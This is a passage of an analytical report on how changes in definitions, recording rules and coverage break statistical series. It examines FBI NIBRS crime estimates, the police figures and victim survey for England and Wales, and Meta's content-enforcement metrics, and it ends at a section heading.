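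For most of the country, an analyst could still produce a count under the old definition of rape, because NIBRS records the components of the new category separately. The analyst can select rapes with female victims and leave out the rest. This is impossible for agencies that send only a monthly total for rape.

Keeping two series also creates a risk of combining them by mistake. After data users raised concerns, the FBI found in 2024 that its public data website had been adding the old and new counts together. The Illinois State Police's *Updated Rape Information on the CDE* (2024) reproduces the FBI's notice, which lists the errors by year. The site displayed 174,975 rapes instead of 130,236 for 2017, and 198,687 instead of 120,437 for 2023. From 2017 to 2023, the displayed count rose by 14%, while the correct count fell by 8%. The mistake did not affect the FBI's annual tables or violent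 crime totals. The site now shows counts under the old definition for years before 2013, under both definitions for 2013 to 2017, and under only the new one after that.

### The hierarchy rule

The second revision changed how police count crimes. Under the old format, the Summary Reporting System, agencies sent monthly tallies of a short list of offences. If one incident involved several of them, police counted only the most serious, a practice called the hierarchy rule. From most to least serious, the order was homicide, rape, robbery, aggravated assault, burglary, larceny (theft other than of vehicles) and motor vehicle theft. The rule had exceptions for a few offences, such as arson.

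Suppose a robber fatally injures a victim. In the old system, only the murder would appear in the national figures. In NIBRS, both the murder and the robbery would appear, because police can report up to ten offences per incident.

The switch raised crime counts only slightly, although some police administrators had feared that it would look like a crime wave. A study of early adopters, cited in the Brennan Center's *Understanding the FBI's 2021 Crime Data* (2022), suggests that about 90% of incidents involve a single offence and that counts rise by perhaps 2 to 5%. An earlier FBI study (2015) of 2014 data found more than one offence in 10.6% of incidents, but a rise of only 2.1% in the offences that the old system counted. The second figure is probably lower because many of the additional offences, such as vandalism or drug possession, were not among those the old system counted.

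The effect depends on an offence's place in the hierarchy. The murder count cannot change, because no offence ranks above murder. Hanson (2021), in *The National Incident-Based Reporting System (NIBRS)*, a report for Congress, gives these increases in the 2014 counts: less than 0.1% for rape, 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault, 1.0% for burglary, 2.6% for larceny and 2.7% for motor vehicle theft.

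A study published in 2000 found a 0.5% fall in burglary, which came from a different counting rule. The FBI (2023) explains that if a thief breaks into ten units at a storage facility, the old system counts ten burglaries and NIBRS counts one.

Percentage changes can be much larger in small places. A town with two robberies in a year, one of which ended in murder, records one robbery under the old rule and two under the new one, an increase of 100%. According to Hanson, the FBI's two remedies are to publish the raw numbers or several years of data in both formats.

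The second remedy is easy to apply because a NIBRS record contains all the information required to count crimes under the old rule. A computer can keep the most serious offence in each incident and discard the others, and the FBI still does this every year to continue its long series. The reverse conversion is impossible because a monthly tally does not record which offences occurred together. The change in counting rules therefore did not have to cause a break in the series.

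### A third of the country missing

The break in the data came from incomplete coverage. NIBRS began receiving data in 1989, but by 2012 only about a third of agencies used it, covering about 30% of the population, according to the International Association of Chiefs of Police (IACP, 2022). In 2016 the FBI announced that it would retire the old format in January 2021. Switching to NIBRS was expensive for small departments. Anderson, South Carolina, a town of about 27,000 people with 100 police officers, received an initial estimate of $130,000 to $200,000.

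When the deadline arrived, many agencies were still using the old format. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *NIBRS Estimation Project* reports that 67.9% of agencies, covering 65.7% of the population, participated in 2021, including agencies that submitted data for only part of the year. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, reported that agencies with a full year of data covered just over half of the population, compared with more than 95% in the FBI's earlier reports.

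The missing third of agencies was unevenly spread across the country. New York City did not send a full year of data, and only 13% of agencies in New York State did. San Francisco did not expect to finish its transition until 2025. But Michigan, Texas and Virginia had good coverage.

If the crime rate in the missing areas were 20% higher than in the areas that reported, scaling up the reported figures to the whole population would underestimate national crime by 6.4% (1 ÷ (0.657 + 0.343 × 1.2) = 0.936). That error is larger than the largest effect anyone attributed to the hierarchy rule, and it is in the opposite direction.

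### How statisticians filled the gap

The FBI and the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, hired the research institute RTI International to estimate the missing data. *NIBRS Estimation and Extract File Creation Methodology Report* (Berzofsky, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the process, mostly with data from 2023.

Analysts first check the quality of the data. They confirm that every incident has its linked records of offences, victims and offenders. They look for months in which an agency reported far fewer crimes than usual, which often means that some reports never arrived. They also look for agencies that enter "unknown" suspiciously often. The FBI raises such problems with the agencies.

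The program then imputes missing data, which means it fills gaps with plausible values. If a victim's age is missing, the program copies it from a similar incident. If an agency reported for at least three months but not all twelve, the program copies a similar agency's incidents for the missing months. It also treats months with unusually low counts as missing. An agency with fewer than three usable months is treated as not having reported at all.

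Weighting then compensates for the agencies that did not report. The program sorts all agencies into 15 groups by type and population, and gives each reporting agency a weight. If an agency's weight is 3, each of its incidents counts three times. The program chooses weights that make each group's totals match benchmarks for violent crime, property crime and seven separate offences. If a group's benchmark is 900 robberies and its reporting agencies recorded 600, their weights must average about 1.5 for robbery. The same weights must also make the group's other totals match their benchmarks.

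The benchmarks come from counts in the old format. For agencies that send neither format, statisticians estimate the count from the agency's own history or from similar agencies. In 2021 hardly any agencies sent old-format counts, so if the same method applied, the benchmark for most missing agencies was itself an estimate. A sudden change in New York City that year could have affected the national figure only if similar reporting cities changed in the same way.

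The last step is to calculate a margin of error. The usual formula assumes a random sample, but agencies joined NIBRS when they were ready, so Berzofsky and colleagues add a term for bias:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

95% interval = estimate ± 1.96 × √(mean squared error)

The true bias is unknown, so the statisticians estimate it by comparing the first estimate with a second one based on the make-up of the population instead of past crime counts. If both estimates err in the same direction, the interval will be too narrow.

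Local estimates are much less reliable than national ones. In 2023 most national totals were within 10% of their benchmarks. But in one judicial district where NIBRS covered 60.3% of the population, the murder estimate was 47.9% too high, while in another with 91.9% coverage it was 0.65% too low. The agencies therefore withhold an estimate if coverage is below 80% and the error is at least 30% of the estimate. They also withhold all figures for a state if data are missing from any agency serving at least 10% of its people, which rules out an estimate for New York State without data from New York City.

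### Comparing 2020 with 2021

*The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024* (Remrey and Tinney, 2026) combines old-format counts with NIBRS data converted to the old format. It estimates that the violent crime rate was between 3.77 and 3.91 per 1,000 people in 2020 and between 3.56 and 3.96 in 2021. The midpoints of these intervals suggest a fall of 2%. If the two errors are independent, the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 8% to a rise of about 3%, so the figures cannot show whether violent crime rose or fell. They do rule out a large increase, as long as the estimate of bias is sound. The national victim survey, which does not depend on police records, found 5.6 violent crimes per 1,000 people in both years.

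The evidence on property crime is a little stronger. Its rate fell from about 19.3 to 18.3 per 1,000, and the same calculation gives a range from almost no change to a fall of 10%.

The FBI's 20-year chart has no intervals. It shows the robbery rate falling by 21%, from 71.2 per 100,000 in 2020 to 56.3 in 2021, then rising by 19% to 67.2 in 2022. The missing agencies probably account for much of that swing. Larceny appears to rise by 11% from 2021 to 2022, but the 2022 rate is less than 3% above the 2020 rate.

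### Criticism, and the return of the old format

The Brennan Center warned in October 2022 that a precise national murder rate or violent crime rate for 2021 would probably be impossible, and that the intervals around the estimates might be too wide to show whether some crimes had risen or fallen. It pointed readers to other sources, including the CDC's homicide data and police figures from 27 cities, which both indicated that murder rose in 2021, but more slowly than in 2020. The FBI's chart instead shows the murder rate falling slightly, from 6.6 to 6.5.

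The Justice Department had been more confident. In its summary of the Office of Justice Programs' *Estimation Procedures for Crimes in the United States Based on NIBRS Data* (2022), published two months earlier, it promised that the estimates would be a "reliable and accurate source of information" despite changes in methods and data. The FBI has since moved closer to the critics' view. In footnotes in its 2026 release, it describes the 2021 estimates in the 20-year charts as "below a statistically acceptable level to be nationally representative" and not comparable with other years. The Bureau of Justice Statistics still publishes a figure for 2021, with an interval almost three times as wide as the one for 2020. The interval is more useful than the footnote for comparing the two years, because it limits how large the change can have been.

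The FBI also reversed the decision that had caused the gap by again accepting old-format counts, starting with 2022, from agencies that had not switched. By 2023 the two formats together covered 94% of the population. If the FBI had kept accepting the old format until most large cities had switched, it would have avoided most of the damage. But this would also have reduced the pressure on agencies to switch, and participation in NIBRS had grown slowly for three decades without a deadline.

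Both formats remain in use. In 2025, 15,099 agencies covering 89.5% of the population reported through NIBRS, and another 1,976 agencies covering 6.7% sent old-format counts. Every city agency serving a million or more people supplied a full year of data. The FBI publishes one set of national estimates in the old format, for tracking long-term trends, and a more detailed set from NIBRS alone. It advises readers to treat them as analogous measures and not to regard either as more accurate.

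To measure year-to-year changes, the FBI also compares only agencies that reported for at least six of the same months in both years. This avoids most coverage problems, because an agency that joins or leaves cannot affect the result. The FBI's national estimates show that violent crime fell by 9.3% from 2024 to 2025. Among the matched agencies, the fall ranged from 6.0% in rural counties to 15.3% in cities of 500,000 to 999,999 people. Total coverage rose only from 95.6% to 96.2% of the population, so missing agencies cannot explain a decline of that size.

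## Crime in England and Wales: police records and the victim survey

Double coding works only on recorded cases. If police officers decline to record an allegation as a crime, statisticians have nothing to reclassify. One remedy is a second measure of the same harm that does not depend on the recording rules. The Crime Survey for England and Wales has provided one since 1982. Its interviewers ask people what crimes they have experienced, whether or not the police know about them. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes the results beside the police figures, and for most of the past decade the two sets of figures on violence have conflicted.

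### How the survey works

Interviewers visit addresses chosen at random from a national postal list. At each address they randomly select one person aged 16 or over, and they may not accept a substitute. They ask about the previous 12 months and take details of up to six incidents. Trained coders then decide, without police involvement, whether each incident was a crime and, if so, which offence. According to ONS's *User guide to crime statistics for England and Wales* (2026), interviewers spoke to 31,350 people in the year to March 2026.

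Statisticians weight the answers so that the sample matches the population, then multiply the resulting rate by the number of people or households. A rate of 19 violent incidents per 1,000 adults, for example, becomes about 926,000 incidents among 48.7 million adults. Interviews take place throughout the year and cover the previous 12 months, so an annual figure spans 23 months of crime and reflects sudden changes gradually.

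Police officers decide whether an allegation is a crime under the Home Office's counting rules, and each force sends its figures to the Home Office every month. These figures include crimes against businesses, children and tourists, and offences without a victim, such as drug possession, all of which the survey leaves out. But the police can't count crimes that nobody reports to them. In the year to March 2026, they knew about only 42% of the survey's incidents in the categories that both sources cover.

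ONS has kept the wording of the survey's core victimisation questions the same since the start, but it has changed how it processes the answers. When a victim suffered a series of similar crimes, the survey used to count at most five of them, so that a few extreme cases would not make the estimates jump. This undercounted repeated violence, for example by a partner. After criticism, ONS replaced the limit of five with one based on the 98th percentile of incident counts for each type of crime. In January 2019 it published new figures for every year back to 1981. It could do this because interviewers had recorded how many incidents each series contained.

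### Changes in what the police record

The Home Office changed its counting rules in 1998, and in April 2002 police forces adopted the National Crime Recording Standard. Under the standard, officers must record any allegation that would be a crime in law unless credible evidence to the contrary is immediately available. Recorded crime rose as a result. Regrouping old records could not make the earlier figures comparable, because those records left out the allegations that officers had declined to record. ONS therefore starts most of its police trends in the year to March 2003. By contrast, when the Home Office cut the number of crime categories from 148 to 126 in 2012, the count still covered the same offences, so statisticians could recalculate the figures back to 2003.

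Officers did not always follow the standard. In January 2014 the statistics regulator withdrew the police figures' accreditation as official statistics because the underlying data might not be reliable. Later that year, police inspectors estimated that forces had recorded only 81% of the crimes they should have, and 67% of violent crimes. Later inspections show that recording then improved. The last column of this table shows how much recorded crime would rise from better recording alone.

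| Share of reported crimes that police recorded | 2014 | 2025 | Resulting increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crime except fraud | 80.5% | 94.8% | 18% |
| Violent crime | 66.9% | 93.6% | 40% |
| Sexual offences | 74.2% | 95.9% | 29% |

If victims had reported 1,000 violent crimes in each year, the police would have recorded 669 in 2014 and 936 in 2025. Better recording alone could therefore produce a large apparent rise in violence. These numbers are only a rough guide, because ONS considers it impossible to quantify the effect of better recording on the published figures.

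The recording rules also kept changing. Since April 2015 the police have had to record crimes reported by parents, carers and professionals such as doctors, even if the victim does not confirm them. In 2018 they began to record stalking, harassment and coercive behaviour in addition to any other crime in the same report. If a woman reported that a former partner had harassed her for months and once hit her, the police counted two crimes from 2018 until mid-2023. Since then they have normally counted only the harassment, so the assault does not appear in the figures. The usual rule resembles the FBI's old hierarchy rule, but a course of harassment can now take precedence over a more serious offence.

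### Which series to believe

ONS's *Exploring diverging trends between the Crime Survey for England and Wales* (2024) describes how statisticians compared the two sources. They selected eight groups of offences that both cover, including assault, burglary and bicycle theft. From the survey they kept only the incidents that, according to the victim, had come to the attention of the police. They then calculated a divergence ratio:

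divergence ratio = offences the police recorded ÷ survey incidents the police knew about

If the survey and the police records were both complete, the ratio would be 1. It fell gradually between 2004 and 2013, which ONS interprets as a sign that the police were following the counting rules less closely over time. A gradual change like this has no start date or new rulebook, so nobody would have thought to double-code the records. The ratio then rose from 0.73 in the year to March 2015 to 1.09 in the year to March 2017 and 1.81 in the year to March 2023.

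The ratio rose because the two counts moved in opposite directions. The police recorded 1.7 million of these offences in the year to March 2014 and about 2.4 million ten years later, judging from the ratio of 1.63. Over the same decade, the survey's count fell from more than 2 million to 1.5 million.

ONS concluded that the rise in the police figures came mainly from better recording. When its statisticians removed violence from both series, the remaining trends were similar. The inspectors had also found that violence was the worst recorded category, and that its recording later improved a lot. Nothing obvious had changed in the survey. Its response rate stayed between 70% and 75% from 2013 to 2019, so the sharp fall in responses after that cannot explain why the two series diverged.

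Better recording can push the ratio up to 1 but not beyond it, unless the police record crimes that did not happen. For violence, the ratio in the year to March 2024 was 2.64, with a 95% interval from 2.06 to 3.68. The survey therefore had to be missing some violence that the police knew about. ONS tested three explanations, each of which lowers the ratio on its own:

- Adding violence against children aged 10 to 15, whom the main survey does not interview, reduces it to 2.01.
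- Removing domestic violence from both sources reduces it to 1.89. People rarely disclose such violence to an interviewer. In one year the face-to-face questions implied 72,000 victims, and questions that people answered privately on a tablet implied 491,000 victims of domestic abuse involving force.
- Counting every incident in a series, without a limit, reduces it to 1.44.

With all three adjustments, the ratio for violence was 0.51 in the year to March 2016 and 1.01 in the year to March 2020. ONS treats this rise as support for its explanation, and a rise is consistent with it. But the ratio doubled, while the improvement inspectors measured between 2014 and 2021, from 67% to 90%, would raise it by only about a third. Chance could account for much of the rest, because the survey's estimate of violence is imprecise without a limit on repeat incidents. For the year to March 2024, its range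 was 1.1 million to 3.0 million.

The newest figures also conflict. ONS's October 2026 release reports that police-recorded violence without injury rose by 2% in the year to June 2026, from 819,402 offences to 834,095, while the survey's estimate fell by 35%, to 481,000. ONS prefers the survey for trends in violence, but its argument applies to the long run. About 1.1% of adults told interviewers that a stranger or an acquaintance had been violent towards them, or roughly 340 people in a sample of 31,000. The survey's figure for all violence, 939,000 incidents, did not change significantly over the year, though it was 36% lower than a decade earlier. That ten-year fall is much better evidence of a trend than the 35% drop in one category in one year.

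### Adding fraud to the total

For its first three decades, the survey did not count fraud or computer misuse, such as hacking and viruses. ONS added questions on both in October 2015, at first for half the sample. It published the first estimates in July 2016, separately from the headline total. It added the new offences to that total in January 2017, once it had a full year of answers, and waited for a second full year before publishing year-on-year comparisons.

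Adding fraud and computer misuse nearly doubled the total. For long-term comparisons, ONS also kept a total with the old coverage. This was much easier than running two definitions of rape side by side, as the FBI did, because the fuller total is the old one plus the new offences. The old-coverage figures below are the headline figures in the ONS release minus fraud and computer misuse.

| Survey estimate, millions of incidents | Year to March 2017 | Year to June 2026 | Change |
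|---|---|---|---|
| Old coverage (theft, violence, robbery, criminal damage) | 6.0 | 4.4 | −27% |
| Fraud and computer misuse | 5.2 | 5.3 | +2% |
| Headline | 11.2 | 9.7 | −14% |

Both totals are correct, but the headline measures how much crime people now experience, while the total on the old coverage tracks only the crimes that the survey has always measured. Theft, violence and criminal damage together peaked at 19.5 million incidents in 1995 and have since fallen by 78%, to 4.3 million. Comparing the 1995 figure with today's headline of 9.7 million would wrongly suggest a fall of only 50%. The main points of the October 2026 release give only the fuller total, so a reader who goes no further has to subtract the added crimes to get the comparable figure.

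At least some readers understood the change. The College of Policing, the professional body for police in England and Wales, attributed the increase in the first full-year figures to the survey's wider coverage, calling it "unsurprising" that digital crimes had significantly increased the number of incidents.

### Testing new questions on half the sample

Widening an existing category is harder than adding a new one. The survey's questions on domestic abuse, which people answer privately on a tablet, had hardly changed since 2004. They did not match the definition in the Domestic Abuse Act 2021 or cover controlling or coercive behaviour, an offence since 2015. The old set had one question on emotional and financial abuse, with three examples. The new set lists ten such behaviours, and people answer for each. It also has separate questions about current and former partners, because people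 still living with an abuser often do not recognise the abuse.

From April 2023 to March 2025, half of the respondents answered the old questions and half answered the new ones. A split-sample trial like this takes the place of double coding when the questions themselves change. If the halves were chosen at random, any difference between them too large to be chance must come from the questions.

ONS (2025) reports that just under 20,000 people had received each set of questions, old and new, by September 2024. Of these, 3.2% refused to answer the new questions and 1.8% refused to answer the old ones. From the first year of responses to the new questions, ONS (2024) estimated that 8.0% of people had experienced domestic abuse in the previous year and 26.1% since the age of 16. The 95% interval for the one-year figure was 1.3 percentage points wide, compared with 1.0 for the old questions,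 so the trial could detect a difference of about 0.8 points.

The results also depended on how many behaviours a respondent had to select to be counted as a victim. ONS requires at least one, in line with the Act. Requiring two would have lowered the one-year figure from 8.0% to 5.0%.

The question on physical abuse was almost the same in both sets. The old version gave a higher figure for abuse since the age of 16 but a lower one for the previous year. ONS suggested that the question's position or layout might explain the first difference but had no explanation for the second. Even for this question, converting old figures to new ones would have needed a factor below 1 for abuse since 16 and another above 1 for the previous year.

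ONS ended the old series without publishing a conversion. It argued that the new questions cover too many additional kinds of abuse for a comparison to make sense, and told readers not to make one. BBC News' *Millions more counted as domestic abuse victims as definition widens* still compared more than 12 million people with 10 million in older figures, though it made clear that the questions had changed. An official ratio with a margin of error would have helped journalists more than a warning. ONS had the data to calculate one, and after an earlier split-sample trial, which ended in 2013, it adjusted its past figures to make a comparable series.

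*Developing and Testing New Domestic Abuse Questions and Approach* reports that most of the victims and data users ONS consulted considered a better headline measure more important than preserving the time series. In a later ONS survey, 61.5% of respondents thought the benefits of the new estimates outweighed those of a comparable series, but only about 13 people answered.

Continuing the trial would have kept the estimates less precise, because each set of questions reached only half the sample. People who received the new set also skipped the questions on sexual assault and stalking, which made those estimates less precise too. From April 2025 everyone answered the new questions on domestic abuse. In the first year, the share of people who had experienced it rose from 7.8% to 9.6%. ONS thinks part of the increase is real, but that changes to the questionnaire, and the way it introduced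 them, probably affected its size. It can no longer check this by comparing two halves of the sample. Keeping a small group on the trial version for another year would have helped to separate the real increase from the effect of these changes.

### What the survey cannot measure

The victim survey cannot count murders, leaves out businesses and people who live in care homes, student halls or prisons, and is imprecise for rare crimes. ONS therefore uses police data for homicide, robbery and offences involving weapons, and the survey for violence, theft, criminal damage, fraud and computer misuse. For some offences it also has a third source, such as hospital data. Police-recorded knife crime fell by 6% in the year to June 2026, and hospital admissions for assault with a sharp object fell by 8%, which suggests the fall was real.

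The survey's response rate fell from 81% in 1982 to 64% in the year to March 2020. Interviewers stopped visiting homes during the Covid-19 pandemic, and the rate was 42% after they resumed. It has since risen to 48%. ONS found that the lower rate had not made the sample less representative, but weighting can correct only for characteristics that statisticians know about. If victims became less willing than other people to take part, the survey would show a fall in crime that had not happened.

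Francis and Walby point out in *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime* that both series have lost their accreditation at some point. The regulator suspended the survey's accreditation in July 2022 because of the low response rate and restored it in autumn 2024. The police figures are still unaccredited, apart from a separate index of homicides, although a 2024 review found that recording had improved.

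A change in police recording rules can still go unchecked when it affects crimes the survey does not cover. In April 2025 the Home Office clarified that a thief who uses or threatens violence against shop staff has committed robbery of business property. Recorded robbery of business property rose by 67% in the year to June 2026, while robbery of personal property fell by 7%. Total robbery rose by 10%, but it would have fallen by about 5% if business robbery had stayed level. ONS attributes the overall increase mainly to better recording, but the survey cannot confirm this because it does not interview businesses.

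## Facebook: enforcement figures under changing rules

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, writes and enforces the rules for what people may post there, and publishes statistics on how often people break them. Like a victim survey, its main measure of harm, prevalence, comes from a sample rather than from the cases enforcement finds. But Meta's reviewers judge the sample by its current rules, so the measure can change when the rules do. In January 2025 Meta narrowed its hate speech rules and cut back its automatic searches for less serious violations.

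### What Meta measures

Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* covers each policy area separately, including "hateful conduct", the current name for hate speech. Meta uses four main measures:

- Prevalence is the estimated share of content views that are views of rule-breaking content.
- Content actioned is the number of items, such as posts and comments, that Meta acted on under a policy, for example by removing them.
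- The proactive rate is the share of those items that Meta found and acted on before a user reported them.
- Enforcement precision is the share of removals that were correct.

Content actioned depends heavily on how much Meta enforces, just as recorded crime depends on what the police choose to record. If Meta removes a hateful post before anyone sees it, content actioned goes up by one and prevalence does not change. A hateful post that a million people see but Meta never finds raises prevalence without adding to content actioned.

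Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an outside assessment that compared the metrics for the last quarter of 2021 with specified criteria and found them "fairly stated, in all material respects". A check like this can confirm that a company followed its own method in one quarter, but it does not make quarters with different rules comparable.

### How Meta estimates prevalence

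According to Meta's *Prevalence*, reviewers sample content views and label each as violating or not. A view of a post counts once, even if the post contains several photos, and reviewers check the whole post even if the user saw only part of it. If 20 of every 10,000 views showed nudity that broke the rules, the prevalence of nudity would be 0.20%.

Meta gives its estimates as 95% ranges, such as 0.06% to 0.07%. A simple random sample would need about a million views to produce a range that narrow. For some violations, Meta therefore samples more heavily where it expects to find them.

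Suppose that 10% of views are in groups, where 0.5% of views show content that breaks a rule, and 90% are in the main feed, where 0.03% do. Reviewers label 300,000 views from groups and 700,000 from the feed, and find 1,500 violations in groups and 210 in the feed. The rate in the combined sample is 0.17%, which is too high because groups make up 30% of the sample but only 10% of all views. Weighting each part's rate by its share of all views gives the correct figure of 0.077% (0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.03%). The margin of error is about 18% smaller than for a simple random sample of the same size.

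When reviewers find too few violations for an estimate, Meta publishes only an upper limit. For example, if they found none in a random sample of 10,000 views, the limit would be about 0.03%.

Reviewers also make mistakes, so Meta may have two people label the same item and a third settle any disagreement. Small error rates can distort counts of rare events, as they did with the pregnancy checkbox on US death certificates. If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless view in 5,000 as violating, they add 0.02 percentage points to a prevalence that may be only 0.07%.

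### How a change of rules affects each measure

Narrowing a rule and searching less for violations have different effects:

| Measure | Meta narrows a rule | Meta searches less |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Falls, even if people see the same posts | Rises if more rule-breaking posts stay up |
| Content actioned | Falls | Falls |
| Proactive rate | Could rise or fall, depending on how Meta used to find the posts it now allows | Falls |
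| Enforcement precision | Falls if software keeps removing posts that are now allowed | Rises if Meta drops its least reliable searches |

If Meta narrows its hate speech rules and removes fewer posts at the same time, the two effects on prevalence can cancel out. Suppose reviewers label a million views in each of two quarters. In the first quarter, 500 views are of posts that break the rules. Meta then narrows the rules so that 200 of those 500 views would no longer count as violations, and it also removes fewer posts. In the second quarter, 500 views are of posts that break the new rules, and another 350 are of posts that only the old rules banned.

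| Rules applied | First quarter | Second quarter | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in force at the time (published) | 0.050% | 0.050% | None |
| Old rules in both quarters | 0.050% | 0.085% | +70% |
| New rules in both quarters | 0.030% | 0.050% | +67% |

Applying either set of rules to both quarters shows a rise of at least two-thirds. The published figures show no change.

### The log of corrections

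Meta keeps a public list of changes to its figures, Meta's *Corrections and adjustments*. It shows several ways of dealing with a break:

| Change | What Meta did about past figures |
|---|---|
| Errors in counting actions on posts and photos (2019) | Corrected three quarters and published the old and new figures |
| "Cruel and insensitive" content no longer counted as hate speech (2020) | Restated three quarters, but did not list prevalence among the restated measures |
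| Some violent content reclassified as suicide and self-injury (2021) | Restated content actioned for the affected periods |
| Wider definition of an appeal (2022) | Used the new definition from the second quarter of 2022, with no restatement listed |
| Stricter definition of "proactive" (early 2023) | Published rates under both methods for two quarters |
| Phishing no longer counted as spam (late 2023) | Left it out from the third quarter of 2023, with no restatement listed |

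To account for the hate speech change, Meta adjusted its figures for content actioned, proactive rate, appeals and restored content for the last quarter of 2019 and the first two quarters of 2020. Meta could do this because it had records of what it had removed and could assign those items to a different category. If counts from before late 2019 also included cruel and insensitive content, the adjustment only moved the break in the data series to an earlier date.

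To restate prevalence, Meta would have had to review the sampled views again. It has revised a prevalence figure before, in February 2021, when it raised its estimate for violent and graphic content on Facebook in the third quarter of 2020 from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%.

The 2020 entry also mentions that Meta began to remove more types of graphic self-injury content, but it lists no restated quarters for that change. As with any widened category, records of past removals could not show how much earlier content the new rules would have covered.

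When Meta changed how it calculates the proactive rate, it published rates under both methods for the third and fourth quarters of 2022. If software flagged a post on Monday, a user reported it on Tuesday, and Meta removed it on Wednesday, the old method counted the removal as proactive because the software flagged the post first. The new method does not, because the user reported the post before Meta removed it. Meta described the effect of the change as immaterial, and readers can check this by comparing the two sets of rates.

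Later in 2023, Meta changed how it calculated the proactive rate again and stopped treating comments under a reported post as user-reported. The rate rose for several types of violation, but Meta did not mention a second comparison table in the log. The two changes moved the rate in opposite directions. A comparison of early 2022 with late 2023 includes both effects, and readers can measure only the effect of the first change.

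Meta could easily have made the spam figures comparable across the phishing change by publishing the number of phishing items for one past quarter. Readers could then have subtracted it from the old spam total. Without that number, they can't tell how much of any fall in spam between the second and third quarters of 2023 came from the removal of phishing from the category.

In 2019 Meta found that one of its systems had not logged certain removals if nobody tried to view the content within seven days. It could not estimate how many removals were missing, so it could not correct the affected figures and described them as minimums.

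### The changes of January 2025

Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company changed its enforcement. Meta still searched for illegal content and serious violations but relied more on user reports for less serious ones. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes and required more certainty before removing a post. It estimated that one or two of every ten enforcement actions in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding large spam attacks.

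Meta also rewrote its hate speech rules to allow posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025). Benjamin Good, a Meta policy director, later described these as small changes that let people say what they were already saying in Congress and on the news.

The number of hateful items that Meta acted on at Facebook then fell from 5.8 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, the lowest since 2018, and to 1.2 million in the third quarter. The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content* reports that an Australian inquiry asked Good in July 2026 for a plausible explanation of this 79% drop. He replied, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate".

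Narrower rules, fewer searches, stricter thresholds and a real fall in hateful posts would each reduce the count. The timing suggests that the new rules were not the only cause. They were announced in January and should have had most of their effect in the first quarter, yet the count fell by another 65% between the first and third quarters. Reduced enforcement is a likely reason, although Meta's systems may also have taken time to adjust.

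Removals fell in other categories too. Spam removals halved, from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the first quarter of 2025, and new hate speech rules cannot explain that drop. But spam is a weak comparison because Meta expects its spam figures to fluctuate as spammers change tactics.

Prevalence appeared much steadier. Meta described it as "largely unchanged for most problem areas" in the first quarter of 2025 and named two exceptions on Facebook. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%. Hateful conduct was not an exception, but Meta measured its prevalence under the old rules for late 2024 and under the narrower ones for 2025. The figure could therefore stay steady even if people saw more of what Meta used to call hate speech.

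The summaries Meta has published with its figures since January 2025 include no numbers recomputed under the old rules. The correction log has no entry for the rule change either. A copy of the log saved in August 2026 lists its last update as October 2, 2024.

Meta could have measured the effect of narrowing its rules by having reviewers recheck the views they had labelled hateful in late 2024 against the new rules. At a prevalence of 0.05%, a sample of a million views contains about 500 hateful ones. Continuing the old series would take more work, because reviewers would have to apply both sets of rules to each new sample.

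### Changes in how reviewers label the sample

Prevalence has also changed because of the way Meta trains its reviewers. The published figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled in 18 months, and Meta gave several different reasons:

| Quarter | Prevalence | Meta's explanation of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce mistaken removals |
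| Q2 2025 | Higher (summary gives no figure) | Changes made to reduce mistaken removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and new review procedures |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the explanation for that quarter. Meta had reported similar effects before. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed a rise in the same category to better training and stated that the platform did not have more violating content. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed an apparent rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and reported "no actual increase in views".

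These explanations are plausible because better-trained reviewers may catch violations that others missed, but the summaries do not include the comparison that would confirm them. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) reports another apparent rise in nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, and again attributes it to training and review procedures. Meta could test this by having the retrained reviewers relabel the previous quarter's sample and publishing the ratio of the new violation count to the original one. If training and procedures explain the whole rise, that ratio should be about 1.5.

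In its summaries from the last quarter of 2024 to mid-2026, Meta attributed rises to changes in measurement three times, but never attributed a fall to them. It attributed falls to its detection technology, starting with a drop in nudity reported in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Fourth Quarter 2024* (2025). Relabelling old samples would test both kinds of explanation.

In March 2026 Meta announced that its next reports would reflect the use of AI tools to measure prevalence, which may cause another break in the series. The overview of the following report, Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), covers the first half of 2026 and does not mention the new tools or any figures measured with both the old and new methods. It reports that prevalence stayed consistent in most areas, apart from the rise in violent content and a fall in nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%.

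Meta attributes the fall in nudity to language models that helped it find more violations. If similar models also label the sample used to estimate prevalence, they may miss the same posts in both tasks, and prevalence would look lower than it is. Having people label a set of views would show whether this happens.

The same overview puts enforcement precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. In the third quarter of 2025, when Meta first published this measure, it was above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram. Precision does not count the violations that Meta misses. Suppose software removes 1,000 posts, 850 of them correctly. With a stricter threshold, it removes 600, 558 of them correctly. Precision rises from 85% to 93%, but 292 rule-breaking posts that it would have removed before stay up.

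### An outside count of abusive comments

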